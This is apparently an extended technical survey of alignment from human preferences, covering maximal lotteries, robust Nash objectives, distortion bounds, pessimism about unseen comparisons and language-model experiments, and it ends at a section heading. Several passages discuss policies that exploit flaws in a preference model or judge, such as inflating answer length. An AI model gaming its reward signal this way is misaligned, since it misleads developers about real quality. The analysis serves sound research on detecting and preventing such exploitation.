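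A policy that is fair to every group can still lose badly to an opponent. Suppose 99% of people like only response X and 1% like only Y, and each person's reward is 1 for the favourite and 0 for the other. The max-min policy plays X and Y equally often, which gives both groups an average reward of 0.5. Against an opponent that always plays X, it wins only 25.5% of comparisons. The maximal lottery always plays X and never loses more than half the time, but it gives the 1% a reward of 0.

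Which policy is better depends on what the groups want. If Y is a version of the answer that blind users can read with a screen reader, a developer may have good reason to accept the lower win rate. But maximizing the worst-case win rate over opponents will not lead to that policy.

### Several criteria at once

*Back to Blackwell* represents preferences as a list of win rates, one for each criterion, such as accuracy or brevity. The adversary chooses both the opponent and the criterion, so a policy is judged by its lowest win rate across all opponents and criteria.

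When the preferences are uncertain, a policy is no longer guaranteed to win half the time, even if it can give any response. Suppose X always beats Y on accuracy and Y always beats X on brevity. A policy that plays X with probability p wins p/2 of the time against X on accuracy and (1 − p)/2 of the time against Y on brevity. The best choice is p = 1/2, which guarantees a win rate of 0.25. If the opponent had to commit first, the policy could copy it and win half the time on both criteria. The order of moves therefore matters, so self-play, which relies on the minimax theorem, loses its usual justification.

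According to the paper, an adversary that chooses both the opponent and the weighting of the criteria can make every policy look bad, even when some are clearly better than others. This is another reason for the KL penalty on the opponent, besides the effort of searching for the strongest one. With the penalty, the developer can take each prompt, compute a soft minimum for each criterion, and train on the criterion with the lowest value. The worst weighting always puts all the weight on one criterion, so the developer doesn't need to train a second model.

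In the paper's tests, asking a language-model judge about separate criteria made its preferences less cyclic but did not remove all cycles. With models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, the method beat the baselines on instruction following and general chat. A developer still has to choose the criteria carefully, because a trivial criterion can determine the training on any prompt where the policy does worst on it.

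### Choosing the opponent and the preferences together

*Robust Nash Alignment*, which Ahmed and colleagues published in October 2026, lets the adversary choose both the opponent and the preference matrix. With P̂ as the estimated matrix, the objective for each prompt is

max over π of min over ν and P of πᵀPν − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ · KL(ν ‖ π_ref),

where P can be any preference matrix with

D(P, P̂) = Σ KL(P(y beats y') ‖ P̂(y beats y')) ≤ ρ.

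The sum counts each pair once and treats each comparison as the toss of a biased coin. All the pairs share the budget ρ, so a large change to one leaves less for the others. In the three-group example, turning each majority into a tie uses up the following amounts:

| Majority | Estimated share | Budget needed for a tie |
|---|---|---|
| C over A | 0.60 | 0.020 |
| A over B | 0.65 | 0.047 |
| B over C | 0.75 | 0.144 |

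At ρ = 0.05, the adversary can erase C's majority over A or A's majority over B, but not both. The next table shows how a budget of 0.02 affects three policies when there are no KL penalties.

| Policy | Guarantee if the estimates are right | Guarantee at ρ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.400 | 0.304 |
| 0.50 A, 0.20 B, 0.30 C (maximal lottery) | 0.500 | 0.445 |
| 0.50 A, 0.23 B, 0.27 C | 0.493 | 0.454 |

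The adversary reduces the mixtures' win rates less because it must split its budget between pairs and cannot change the result when both sides give the same response. Moving a little probability from C to B lowers the guarantee by 0.007 if the estimates are right and raises it by 0.009 if they are as wrong as the budget allows.

### Why the adversary's problem is hard

For a fixed matrix, the worst opponent reduces the policy's win rate to the soft minimum described earlier. The adversary then has to find the matrix that minimizes this soft minimum. The soft minimum is a concave (dome-shaped) function of the matrix, so its low points are at the edge of the permitted set, and there may be many of them. Ahmed and colleagues point out that minimizing a concave function over a convex set is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every such problem efficiently.

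This general result doesn't show that this problem is hard. Without the KL penalty on the opponent, the problem is easy when the list of responses is short. For each matrix, the worst opponent is then some single response, so we can solve one convex problem per response and take the lowest value.

Ahmed and colleagues replace the original problem with an easier game between four players:

1. Instead of a fixed budget, the adversary pays a charge γ for each unit of divergence. This adds γ · (D(P, P̂) − ρ) to the objective. A player who controls γ raises it when the adversary exceeds the budget and lowers it otherwise.
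2. The charge is set before the opponent moves. The policy and the charge are now on one side, and the opponent and the matrix on the other. This change of order can only lower the value, so the new game never overstates the original guarantee.
3. The charge must stay at or above a minimum γ_min, with τ · γ_min ≥ 1/4. If the opponent changes by s and the matrix by t, the two penalties contribute at least τs²/2 + 2γt², while the interaction between the changes can subtract at most st. The condition makes the penalties large enough to outweigh the interaction, so the game has the shape that standard methods need.
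4. All four players update at once, using their last two gradients to anticipate the next one. The method returns the average policy over all T rounds.

The average policy's value is within O(1/√T) + ργ_min of the best possible. The O(1/√T) term includes the error from keeping every preference probability at least δ away from 0 and 1, where δ shrinks as T grows.

The other term, ργ_min, does not shrink with more rounds. Because γ_min must be at least 1/(4τ), this term is at least ρ/(4τ). At τ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.2, the values in the first experiment, it is at least 1, which is the entire range of possible win rates, so the bound gives no information. Keeping the term below 0.03 at the same ρ would require a τ of at least about 1.7, which would hold the policy very close to the reference. The constant in the O(1/√T) term can also grow like e^(1/τ), which is about 500 million at τ = 0.05.

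Ahmed and colleagues say the ργ_min term disappears if, for every pair of policies the two sides might use, some best value of the charge is at least γ_min. But when both sides use the same policy, the win rate is one half under every matrix, so the best charge is zero. Both sides can always use the reference policy, so the condition as stated never holds. The general bound does not depend on this condition.

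### Three experiments

The experiments test versions of the method that the theorems do not cover, and the paper says so: "None of them verifies the guarantees".

In the first experiment, Ahmed and colleagues generated 60 games, each with three responses that beat one another in a cycle. One response beats another by only 1.5 to 4 percentage points, and the other two majorities are 25 to 40 points above one half. They compared robust training with NashMD, an ordinary NLHF method, and with the best possible robust value. Robust training solved the adversary's problem exactly, so the experiment tests the objective and not the four-player algorithm.

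| Budget in training and testing | Gain over NashMD | Share of the gap to the optimum closed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.016 | 91% |
| 0.2 | 0.031 | 96% |
| 0.4 | 0.049 | 97% |

When the training and test budgets matched, robust training did better in all 60 games. Training with too large a budget hurt performance when the preferences changed little. The policy trained at ρ = 0.4 did worse than NashMD in every game at a test budget of 0.05, and in three quarters of them at 0.10. The policy trained at 0.2 also did worse on average at 0.05.

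The paper describes the two large majorities as too large for the adversary to reverse, requiring a divergence of 0.5 or more. By the paper's own divergence measure, reversing them requires between 0.14 and 0.51. The adversary can therefore reverse some of them at ρ = 0.2 and most of them at ρ = 0.4. This means the games test fragile majorities less purely than the paper suggests, but it doesn't affect the measured gains.

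The second experiment used 8,000 opening sentences from IMDb film reviews, with eight machine-written continuations of each. Three scoring rules simulated annotators who prefer detailed, concise or balanced text. Ahmed and colleagues drew 600 altered preference matrices per prompt and counted how often the robust policy won at least half of its comparisons with NashMD. It did so for 98.6% of matrices with a training budget of 0.01 and a test budget of 0.05, and for at least 76.6% in each of the 25 budget combinations.

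These figures are weaker evidence than they look. An exact copy of NashMD would score 100%, because it would win half the time against NashMD under every matrix. A score of 98.6% could therefore come from a policy that differs very little from NashMD. The test also uses randomly chosen matrices and a single opponent, so it doesn't measure the worst case.

For the third experiment, they trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. A trained opponent replaced the exact one, and a small neural network altered the preferences of the training judge. Three larger language models that had no part in training then compared the summaries with NashMD's on 1,000 posts:

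| Training budget | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemma-4 | Nemotron-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.708 | 0.577 | 0.492 |
| 0.05 | 0.625 | 0.615 | 0.732 |

Each win rate has a margin of error of about 0.03, so the robust policy won five comparisons and tied one. No training budget was best for all three judges. With a Bradley–Terry judge in training and a second base model, the results were more mixed, with eight wins, three ties and one loss.

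The wins show that robust training can help under judges with different tastes, but the reason is unclear. NashMD trains against a mixture of its own policy and the reference policy, so some of the gain from robust training may come from the new trained opponent rather than the altered preferences. Some may also come from length, since language-model judges often favour longer answers and the robust summary is longer in all four pairs printed in the paper. Four pairs are too few to settle whether length matters, but comparing summaries of equal length would settle it.

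### When both layers are worth having

Taking the worst case over both opponents and preferences makes most sense when an opponent knows the true preferences better than the developer does. For example, a competitor with many more users can find out where the developer's estimates are wrong and exploit those errors in its answers.

If competitors know no more than the developer, the case is much weaker. The win rate is linear in the preference matrix, so its average over all plausible matrices equals the win rate under the average matrix. A developer who wants the best average result against such opponents can compute the ordinary maximin policy for the average matrix.

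The more data there is, the less the extra layer can help. By Pinsker's inequality, the squared changes that a budget ρ allows add up to at most ρ/2 across all pairs, so no win rate can change by more than √(ρ/2). Without KL penalties, the maximal lottery for the estimated matrix guarantees a win rate of at least 0.50 − √(ρ/2). No policy can guarantee more than 0.50, so robust training can raise the guarantee by at most √(ρ/2). With three responses and 100 comparisons per pair, ρ is about 0.039 for a 95% confidence region, and the largest possible gain is 0.14. With 10,000 comparisons per pair, the largest possible gain falls to 0.014. Collecting that many comparisons may be simpler than training against a second adversary.

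When both allowances for uncertainty are large, the resulting policy can also ignore the evidence. In the three-group example, once ρ reaches about 1.9, the adversary can make the policy lose whenever its response differs from the opponent's. The policy then scores only when the two responses match, which counts as half a win, so its guaranteed win rate is half the probability of its least likely response. It does best by playing A, B and C equally often, which guarantees 1/6. Exact copies of a response again affect the result, because the adversary can change people's opinions of each copy separately.

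Combining the worst opponent with the worst annotator group again gives a guarantee of at most 1/6 here. If only the first group's opinions count and the opponent plays A, the policy wins only when it also plays A, and then only half the time. The same holds for the other groups and their favourites.

A developer can avoid much of this by allowing only the changes in preferences that seem likely. If the three groups keep their opinions but each group's share could be off by up to five percentage points, the maximal lottery still wins at least 46% of the time against any opponent.

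## Does the objective remove the dependence on which pairs were compared?

With enough data, a maximal lottery does not depend on how often each pair of responses appears in training, whereas the scores of a Bradley–Terry reward model do. The lottery still needs data on the pairs that affect it, because it does not assume that preferences are consistent, which is the assumption a reward model uses to infer missing comparisons.

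### Leaving out one pair

In the three-group example, A beats B with probability 0.65, B beats C with 0.75 and C beats A with 0.60. Suppose the training data cover only two of these pairs. Three scores can match two win rates exactly, so the fit looks perfect, but the winner depends on which pair is missing:

| Missing pair | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
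| A and C | 1.72 | 1.10 | 0 | A |
| A and B | 0 | 1.50 | 0.41 | B |
| B and C | 0.62 | 0 | 1.02 | C |

Pásztor and colleagues use this kind of cycle to argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is sensitive to which pairs are compared. More data on the same two pairs would not help, because the scores already fit those comparisons.

### Scores as win rates against the training data

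Covering every pair doesn't solve the problem, because the frequencies still matter. Suppose the developer draws both responses in each pair independently from a comparison distribution μ. With unlimited data and a separate score for each response, the best scores satisfy, for every response y,

Σ μ(z) · σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ μ(z) · P(y beats z).

The right-hand side is y's Borda score, its average win rate against the training responses. The left-hand side is the average win rate that the scores predict, and it rises with r(y). This is why a reward model ranks responses by their Borda scores, the result from Halpern and colleagues mentioned earlier. In the example, changing μ is enough to make any of the three responses win:

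| Share of A, B and C in the training pairs | Borda score of A | Borda score of B | Borda score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0.517 | **0.533** | 0.450 |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | **0.570** | 0.520 | 0.370 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.505 | 0.405 | **0.555** |

Training on these scores amounts to finding the best reply to an opponent whose answers resemble those in the training data. Developers rarely choose that opponent deliberately. If they sample the responses from a language model, the opponent is whatever mixture of answers and paraphrases the model happened to produce.

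Halpern and colleagues describe one repair, which weights each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closest to it. Ten paraphrases of one answer then share roughly the weight of a single answer. The developer has to decide how to measure closeness, so the result depends on that decision rather than on how many similar responses happened to be sampled.

### Why the frequencies drop out of a maximal lottery

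A maximal lottery uses a separate estimate for each pair, which is the number of times y beat y' divided by the number of times annotators compared them. Sampling a pair ten times as often multiplies both numbers by about ten, so the ratio stays roughly the same. If every pair keeps appearing as the data grow, the estimates approach the true win rates, so all three rows of the table above lead to the same lottery.

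With limited data, how often each pair is compared still affects the size of the errors. If every estimated win rate is within e of the truth, the lottery computed from the estimates guarantees a win rate of at least 0.50 − e. Suppose only 100 of 10,000 comparisons are between A and C. There is about a 2% chance that most of those 100 annotators prefer A, although C is the true favourite. The estimated lottery would then always play A, and its guarantee would be 0.40 instead of 0.50.

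When the two responses in each comparison are drawn independently, two uncommon responses are rarely compared with each other. If each makes up 1% of the draws, only about 2 in 10,000 comparisons will be between them.

In practice, a neural network estimates the win rates for all pairs at once. If it cannot fit them all, frequently compared pairs influence the fit more, so the sampling frequencies matter again. Halpern and colleagues report an extreme failure of this kind in reward models. When the reward has to be a linear function of fixed features, training can score one response below another even when every annotator prefers the first. A preference model does not assume a single score for each response, but its architecture can still limit which win rates it can fit.

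### What the dependence costs users

Gölz and colleagues measure how much satisfaction users lose when a method learns only from comparisons. In their model, a user gets a utility u(y) between 0 and 1 from each response y, and prefers y to y' with probability σ(β(u(y) − u(y'))). Users can have completely different utilities, but they all share the same reliability parameter β.

A method's *distortion* is the highest average utility that any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy that the method returns. The bounds are for the worst possible population and unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 2 means that users may get only half of the achievable average utility. For large β, the results are:

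| Method | No KL limit | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| NLHF | about β/2 | about β/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | at least about β, at most of order β² | at least exponential in β, and unbounded for some correlated pairs |
| Any method with one comparison per user | at least about β/2 | at least about β/2 |

The bound for NLHF holds for any way of sampling pairs, provided that every pair has some chance of appearing. This includes correlated pairs, where the choice of one response affects which response it is compared with. The bound is exactly (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)). If users choose their least favourite response over their favourite 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and the bound is 2.34.

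No method can do better with one comparison per user. The proof uses a population in which a small minority gets a utility of 1 from one special response and 0 from the others, while everyone else gets a little utility from every response except that one. The groups can be sized so that every pair of responses ties. The special response then has about β/2 times the average utility of the others, but the data can't be used to identify it.

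The same problem affects leaderboards that fit Bradley–Terry scores. Gölz and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers, deliberately samples new and highly ranked models more often. Its pairs are therefore correlated, and a model's rank can partly depend on which models it was compared with.

### Why the NLHF bound holds

The proof replaces the curved function σ with straight lines, because averages of straight-line functions depend only on average utility:

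1. Let L = 1/4 be the slope of σ at zero and ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β its average slope between 0 and β. The curve flattens as it rises, so ℓ is smaller than L.
2. For every user, σ(β(u(y) − u(y'))) − 1/2 is at most β(L · u(y) − ℓ · u(y')). Averaging over users turns this into a statement about win rates and average utilities.
3. The NLHF policy wins at least half the time against every policy within the KL limit, including the one with the highest average utility. So L times the average utility of the NLHF policy is at least ℓ times the highest achievable average.
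4. The distortion is therefore at most L/ℓ, which is the bound above.

These steps don't use the comparison distribution. A Borda winner, however, is only certain to do well against that distribution, so the proof for RLHF has to compare both the Borda winner and the best response with it. This brings in the factor L/ℓ twice and gives a bound of order β².

The guarantee covers only average utility, and it weakens as users become more consistent. If they always choose the response they like better, as in the three-group example, β is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Comparisons then show which response each user prefers but not by how much.

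### How RLHF can do much worse

The exponential result comes from training pairs that differ greatly from the responses the policy can give. Following the construction by Gölz and colleagues, suppose β = 5 and there are three responses, X, Y and Z. For 97% of users, X has a utility of 0.2, Y has 0 and Z has 1. For the other 3%, Y has a utility of 1, and X and Z have 0. Z makes up 99% of the responses in the training pairs, and X and Y make up 0.5% each.

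X wins 3.2% of its comparisons with Z and Y wins 3.6%, so Y gets a slightly higher reward than X. Annotators prefer X 71% of the time when they compare X and Y directly, but such comparisons are too rare to change the rewards.

This would do no harm if the policy could give Z. But suppose the reference policy gives X and Y about equally often, and Z so rarely that the KL limit leaves almost no room to increase it. The policy can still choose freely between X and Y. RLHF chooses Y, which has an average utility of 0.03, while X has 0.19. NLHF compares X with Y directly and chooses X. With a larger β, a much smaller minority is enough to distort the reward model, so the loss grows exponentially.

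### The same bound for every group

The NLHF bound applies to an average over all users, so a small group can still do very badly. In the earlier example where 1% of people like only one response, the maximal lottery never gives them that response. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the result to groups, using a policy that takes the user's group memberships as input.

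If the groups don't overlap, a developer can run NLHF separately for each one. If they overlap, 20 groups can produce about a million combinations, too many to train a separate policy for each. Brodkey and colleagues' method, *groupwise learning from human feedback*, trains a single policy on one comparison per user. With enough data, it achieves the same bound of about β/2 in every group at once, measured against the best fixed lottery for that group. The number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group.

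If almost all members of a group share a favourite response and the KL limit allows the policy to give it, the distortion in that group approaches 1. Knowing the groups therefore provides some of the information missing from anonymous comparisons.

Brodkey and colleagues simulated one comparison per person from human ratings of four coffees and used held-out ratings to measure utility. The average distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for NLHF. The result is encouraging for short lists of options, but a language model has far more responses to compare. The developer also has to choose the groups before training and know which groups each user belongs to when the model answers.

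### Which pairs have to be in the data

All these guarantees assume that the win rates are known or that every pair eventually appears in the data. If annotators in the three-group example never compare A with C, the data are consistent with very different lotteries. The maximal lottery always picks A if A beats C, but picks A only 28% of the time if C always beats A.

A reward model needs less data because each response's score applies to every pair that includes it. For 100 responses, 99 well-chosen pairs out of the 4,950 possible are enough to determine all the scores. When preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, a method that doesn't assume this model uses more data than necessary.

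With a reward model, it can be enough for the data to cover one good policy. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, achieve this with χPO, a version of DPO with a stronger penalty. The KL penalty depends on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's new probability and its reference probability. χPO adds a term that depends on the ratio itself, which makes it much harder for the policy to move towards responses that are rare in the data.

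In one example, the reference policy gives a safe response, which has a reward of 0.5, half the time. It gives each of two rare responses 5% of the time, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. The remaining 40% of the time, it gives a fourth response, which also has a reward of 0. If neither rare response appears in the data, training may confuse the two. When that happens with a penalty weight of 0.1, DPO gives the zero-reward rare response 94% of the time, while χPO gives it 26% of the time and the safe response 72%.

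For general preferences, Huang and colleagues prove that covering a good policy is not enough. A small example shows why. Suppose the data contain only A and B, which tie, and nobody has ever compared C with anything. Two possibilities fit the data equally well:

| | A against C | B against C | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility 1 | A wins 70% | B never wins | always A |
| Possibility 2 | A never wins | B wins 70% | always B |

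In each case, the data cover the best policy, which guarantees a win rate of 0.50. But no method can determine from the data which case holds. The safest policy plays A and B 28.6% of the time each and C 42.9%, which guarantees a win rate of only 0.414. More comparisons between A and B would not raise this figure.

Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, work out what coverage two-player games require in general. They construct two games that differ in a single payoff, which the data do not contain. The data cover each game's equilibrium, yet no algorithm can bring the duality gap below 0.25 in both games, however much data it has.

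The data must contain every combination in which at least one player follows the equilibrium. Cui and Du call this *unilateral concentration* and prove that it is sufficient and that no weaker condition is enough for all games. For preferences, this means comparing every response in the maximal lottery with every possible rival. If the lottery always plays one response out of 100, the data must include its comparisons with the other 99, but not the comparisons among those 99. An opponent could use any of them, so the data must be enough to establish that none beats the lottery's response.

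A developer who can still collect comparisons can target these pairs. In the active version of their method, Brodkey and colleagues draw one response from the current policy and the other uniformly from the remaining responses. Their bound on the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy is then proportional to m − 1, where m is the number of responses, instead of m(m − 1)/2 for uniformly random pairs. With 100 responses, the bound is 50 times smaller.

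### Pessimism about unseen comparisons

If the developer can't collect more comparisons, they can be pessimistic and choose the policy that does best under the least favourable preferences consistent with the data. This is the ambiguity-set approach from the previous section, with a very large set wherever data are missing. *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (Gupta, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) shows that this approach can backfire.

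In their example, the data show that response 1 always beats response 2, and response 3 never appears. The adversary chooses both the opponent and the unknown preferences:

1. If the opponent always plays response 3 and it beats everything else, the policy wins only when it also plays response 3, and then only half the time.
2. If the opponent always plays response 1 and it beats everything else, the policy wins only when it also plays response 1, and again only half the time.
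3. The best policy therefore plays responses 1 and 3 half the time each, with a guarantee of 0.25.

Half of the policy's responses are now ones that nobody has evaluated. If response 3 is nonsense that always loses to response 1, a policy that always gives response 1 wins 75% of the time against this supposedly cautious policy. (The paper's formula gives 100%, because it counts a tie between two identical responses as a win.) Pessimism about rewards has the opposite effect, because unseen responses get low scores and the policy avoids them.

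Gupta and colleagues solve this by restricting the opponent to policies that the data cover well. The opponent can then no longer play response 3, and the best policy always gives response 1. In general, their policy wins at least

1/2 − 2√(Cε)

of the time against every covered policy. Here ε is the average disagreement between plausible preference models on pairs like those in the data, and C measures how far a covered policy may depart from the data. C = 4 includes every policy that gives each response at most twice as often as the data do.

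This bound is loose. With C = 4, it gives no guarantee unless ε is below about 0.016. An earlier step in the proof gives a more useful bound, 1/2 minus √C times the root-mean-square disagreement. If that disagreement is 5 percentage points, the guarantee is 0.40. Neither bound covers an opponent whose answers are unlike those in the data, so such an opponent can still win most comparisons.

### Testing pessimism on language models

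For language models, Gupta and colleagues replace the restriction on the opponent with KL penalties in an algorithm called P3O. The policy trains against a moving average of its own past versions, while the preference model changes to make the policy lose more often, with a penalty for departing from what it learned from the data. A variant called PRPO replaces the preference model with a reward model. The practical objective is an upper bound on the intended one, so the theoretical guarantee does not apply to it.

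They first searched exhaustively for the best policies in small games with three responses, one of which rarely appeared in the data. The version with a restricted opponent did well when the rare response was bad. When the rare response was good, methods without pessimism could do better, because a few comparisons were enough to show that it was good.

They then trained a 770-million-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts and an 8-billion-parameter model to act as a helpful assistant, with Gemini 1.5 Flash as the judge. The most informative baseline is Nash-EMA, an NLHF method that also trains against a moving average of its own policies but keeps the preference model fixed. On summarization, P3O and PRPO beat the original model more often than Nash-EMA, DPO and REINFORCE (a standard reinforcement-learning method) did. DPO got much worse with longer training. The three baselines also produced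 longer summaries, while those from P3O and PRPO stayed close to the average length of the preferred summaries in the data.

The results for the assistant were less clear. Nash-EMA did about as well as P3O against the original model and won their direct comparison, but its answers were 40–50% longer, and more than half of them were lists. When the researchers told the judge to favor concise as well as helpful answers, P3O won clearly. Which method did better therefore depends on whether the extra length helps readers or exploits a flaw in the preference model, and a judge that also favors long answers cannot settle this.

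On summarization, REINFORCE inflated the length of its outputs, yet it had a smaller KL divergence from the original model than P3O did. A small KL divergence is therefore weak evidence that a policy has not exploited errors in its training signal. Gupta and colleagues also set to zero the extra penalty that ties the opponent to the training data, because the original models already resembled the source of that data. The experiments therefore barely test the restriction on opponents at this scale.

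## What have experiments with language models shown?

Experiments with language models suggest that training against a changing opponent works better than training against a fixed one. They do not yet show that maximizing the lowest win rate works better than maximizing the average, because none of the experiments below trains one model for each goal and compares the two models against the same opponents.

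Horwitz and colleagues and Pásztor and colleagues tested the methods described in earlier sections. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, trained a model against a whole population of other models. The three studies differ in which opponents they used and in what they measured:

| Study | Opponents in training | Opponents in evaluation | Lowest win rate over opponents |
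|---|---|---|---|
| Horwitz and colleagues | The model itself | One base model at five temperatures, three other models | Not in the main tables, which pool the opponents |
| Pásztor and colleagues | A Follower that revises each answer | The base model and the other trained models | Not highlighted, but the published tables contain it |
| Wu and colleagues | Earlier versions, or models trained with other judges | A fixed baseline for each benchmark | Not reported |

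*Robust Nash Alignment*, whose adversary also changes the preferences, compared its policies with a single opponent, so its results do not fill the gap.

### From a fixed opponent to self-play

An early safety experiment with Gemma-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, compared training with and without self-play. In self-play, the opponent was a recent copy of the model, replaced at intervals. After three rounds of self-play, GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's on 79.5% of test questions and the starting model's on 9.6%. After training on the same number of prompts without self-play, the figures were 30.1% and 15.7%. The remaining questions were ties. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 83 questions, but the gap between the two methods is too large to be chance.

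The experiment supports the self-play procedure as a whole, but it does not isolate the effect of changing the opponent. Self-play also replaced the reference policy at intervals, which let the model move further from its starting point. The model trained without self-play tied 54% of the time, which suggests that it had not changed much. Overfitting to its opponent may explain part of its result but not all of it, because the test opponent was the starting model, which was presumably also the fixed opponent in training. A model that overfits to an opponent should at least do well against that opponent.

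### Averaging over a population

Wu and colleagues argue that training against one opponent at a time makes a model oscillate and explore too narrowly. They trained Gemma-2-9B-it for three rounds. In their main version, the model trains against a mix of its own recent versions, with the weight on each opponent chosen by a grid search. In another version, three models train side by side, each against the other two and each with a different reward model as its judge.

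In the theory, each model maximizes its average win rate over the population, so it can make up for losing to one member by beating the others more often.

The training they ran is even further from a contest with a population, because both responses in each comparison come from the current model. The loss compares the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities with the same difference under a weighted blend of the other models. The other models therefore serve only as a blended reference policy.

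The method still outscored INPO, a self-play method with one opponent, on two benchmarks with GPT-5-mini as the judge. The main version scored 57.3% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 52.3% on Arena-Hard, compared with 56.1% and 48.0% for INPO. On AlpacaEval, the method's score rose from 54.3% with two players to 57.3% with three, but only to 57.4% with four.

The size of the advantage depends on the judge. In repeated runs, the lead over INPO was 4.8 percentage points with an older GPT-4 model as the judge, 1.4 with GPT-4.1 and 1.0 with GPT-5-mini. Each of the two benchmarks compares every model with one fixed baseline, so the results are good evidence that blending several reference models helps against these baselines, but they don't measure the win rate against the worst opponent.

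### The Leader and the Nash policy

Pásztor and colleagues published win rates for every pairing of their models, so we can find each model's lowest. They started from the half-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-0.5B and used prompts from HelpSteer2, a dataset of answers that annotators rated on five qualities. The judge consists of five reward models, one per quality, and an answer's win rate is the share of them that score it above the opponent's answer.

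One experiment compared the Leader with a policy trained with Nash-MD, an NLHF method, and one trained with RLOO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that maximizes a reward. In a separate test, the Follower saw each model's answer and tried to improve on it. The last column below is one minus the Follower's win rate in that test.

| Policy | Against base model | Against RLOO | Against Nash | Against Leader | Against the Follower's revision |
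|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 0.407 | 0.279 | 0.266 | 0.197 |
| RLOO | 0.593 | – | 0.393 | 0.387 | 0.335 |
| Nash | 0.721 | 0.607 | – | 0.497 | 0.400 |
| Leader | 0.734 | 0.613 | 0.503 | – | 0.394 |

Against opponents that answer without seeing the policy's response, the Leader and the Nash policy each have a lowest win rate of about one half, while RLOO's is 0.387. No policy can guarantee a win rate above one half against all policies.

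The last column directly tests the Stackelberg idea. The Leader and the Nash policy do about equally well against the Follower's revisions, with win rates of 0.394 and 0.400, even though the Leader trained against an adversary who sees each answer and so should lose less often. Pásztor and colleagues suggest that this is because many prompts have several good answers, in which case the two equilibria can coincide. It may also be that 1,000 training steps were too few for a difference to emerge, or that the Follower was too weak to reveal one.

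For each method, the researchers kept the training settings that gave the highest win rate against the base model. Choosing the settings that gave the highest worst-case win rate might have led to different policies.

They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a different judge and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 8.8% before training to 35.0% for the Leader and 44.6% for the Follower. The method therefore works at a larger scale, but the test again used only one fixed opponent.

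### The worst prompts in risk-sensitive games

Horwitz and colleagues ran the closest existing test of robustness to new opponents. They fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset that labels answers for both helpfulness and harm. The model played against itself during training. For each response, the risk-sensitive versions drew eight opposing responses and gave more weight to those that the response was least likely to beat. With CVaR at α = 0.25, only the two hardest to beat count.

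In evaluation, the trained models faced eight opponents. Five were the base model at sampling temperatures from 0.1 to 3.0, where higher temperatures make word choice more random. The other three were Qwen-1.5B, Qwen-7B and SmolLM2, which the trained models had not played before, so the evaluation tests whether caution learned in self-play carries over to unfamiliar opponents.

A response won only if the judge preferred it and a separate model rated it as safer. This makes the win rates hard to compare with those in earlier sections. A model playing against a copy of itself can win less than half the time by this measure, because neither response wins when the preferred one is less safe.

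The main results are win rates on the worst eighth of prompts in four test sets. The table shows results for models trained with IPO, a common preference-training loss. In the conflict prompts, the more helpful answer is not the safer one.

| Training | Random prompts | Conflict prompts | Most severe harms | Mildest harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, one opposing sample | 27.1 ± 12.3 | 33.8 ± 9.7 | 57.2 ± 5.7 | 50.8 ± 7.0 |
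| Entropic, less caution | 30.8 ± 8.5 | 37.1 ± 8.6 | 54.8 ± 6.3 | 48.8 ± 6.3 |
| Entropic, more caution | 37.1 ± 9.5 | 40.3 ± 8.9 | 60.9 ± 4.8 | 53.6 ± 7.1 |
| CVaR, α = 0.25 | 36.8 ± 9.1 | 37.2 ± 8.9 | 56.5 ± 5.6 | 49.4 ± 8.1 |
| CVaR, α = 0.125 | 30.8 ± 9.6 | 34.2 ± 9.0 | 56.8 ± 5.4 | 48.6 ± 8.7 |

Horwitz and colleagues emphasize the rise from 27.1% to 37.1% on random prompts, but the error ranges overlap widely, and the worst eighth of 100 prompts is only about a dozen. The more cautious entropic version is also the best of several noisy results, and picking the best tends to exaggerate the gain. It is the only version that beats the risk-neutral model on all four test sets. The other three versions in the table do slightly worse than the risk-neutral model on the two sets sorted by severity.

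Much of the ten-point gain probably comes from drawing more samples rather than from risk sensitivity. The risk-neutral models in the table drew one opposing response at a time, while the risk-sensitive ones drew eight. Averaging over eight samples makes the training signal less noisy, even for a risk-neutral model. Horwitz and colleagues also trained risk-neutral models with eight samples, and in their appendix they describe these as "largely indistinguishable" from the risk-sensitive ones on random prompts.

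With equal numbers of samples, the risk-sensitive models do better than the risk-neutral models on the conflict prompts. The difference is clearer on the most severe harms, where the risk-neutral models have low win rates on more prompts. This comparison is better evidence for caution than the ten-point gain.

Even there, the measure reflects performance on the worst prompts, not against the worst opponent. Suppose that on every prompt a model wins 80% of the time against each of seven opponents and 10% against an eighth. Its pooled win rate is then about 71% on every prompt, so its worst prompts look as good as its average ones, but its win rate against the worst opponent is only 10%.

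In the by-opponent results in the appendix, the more cautious entropic model won at least 80% of the time against all eight opponents on the most severe harms. The base model and an earlier NLHF model won only 20% to 35% of the time against some of them. These results are the closest the study comes to reporting a worst-case win rate. The entropic model's result is impressive, but the more important comparison is with the risk-neutral models trained on eight samples, and the summary tables do not rank any method by its win rate against its worst opponent.

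### Did the robustness cost anything?

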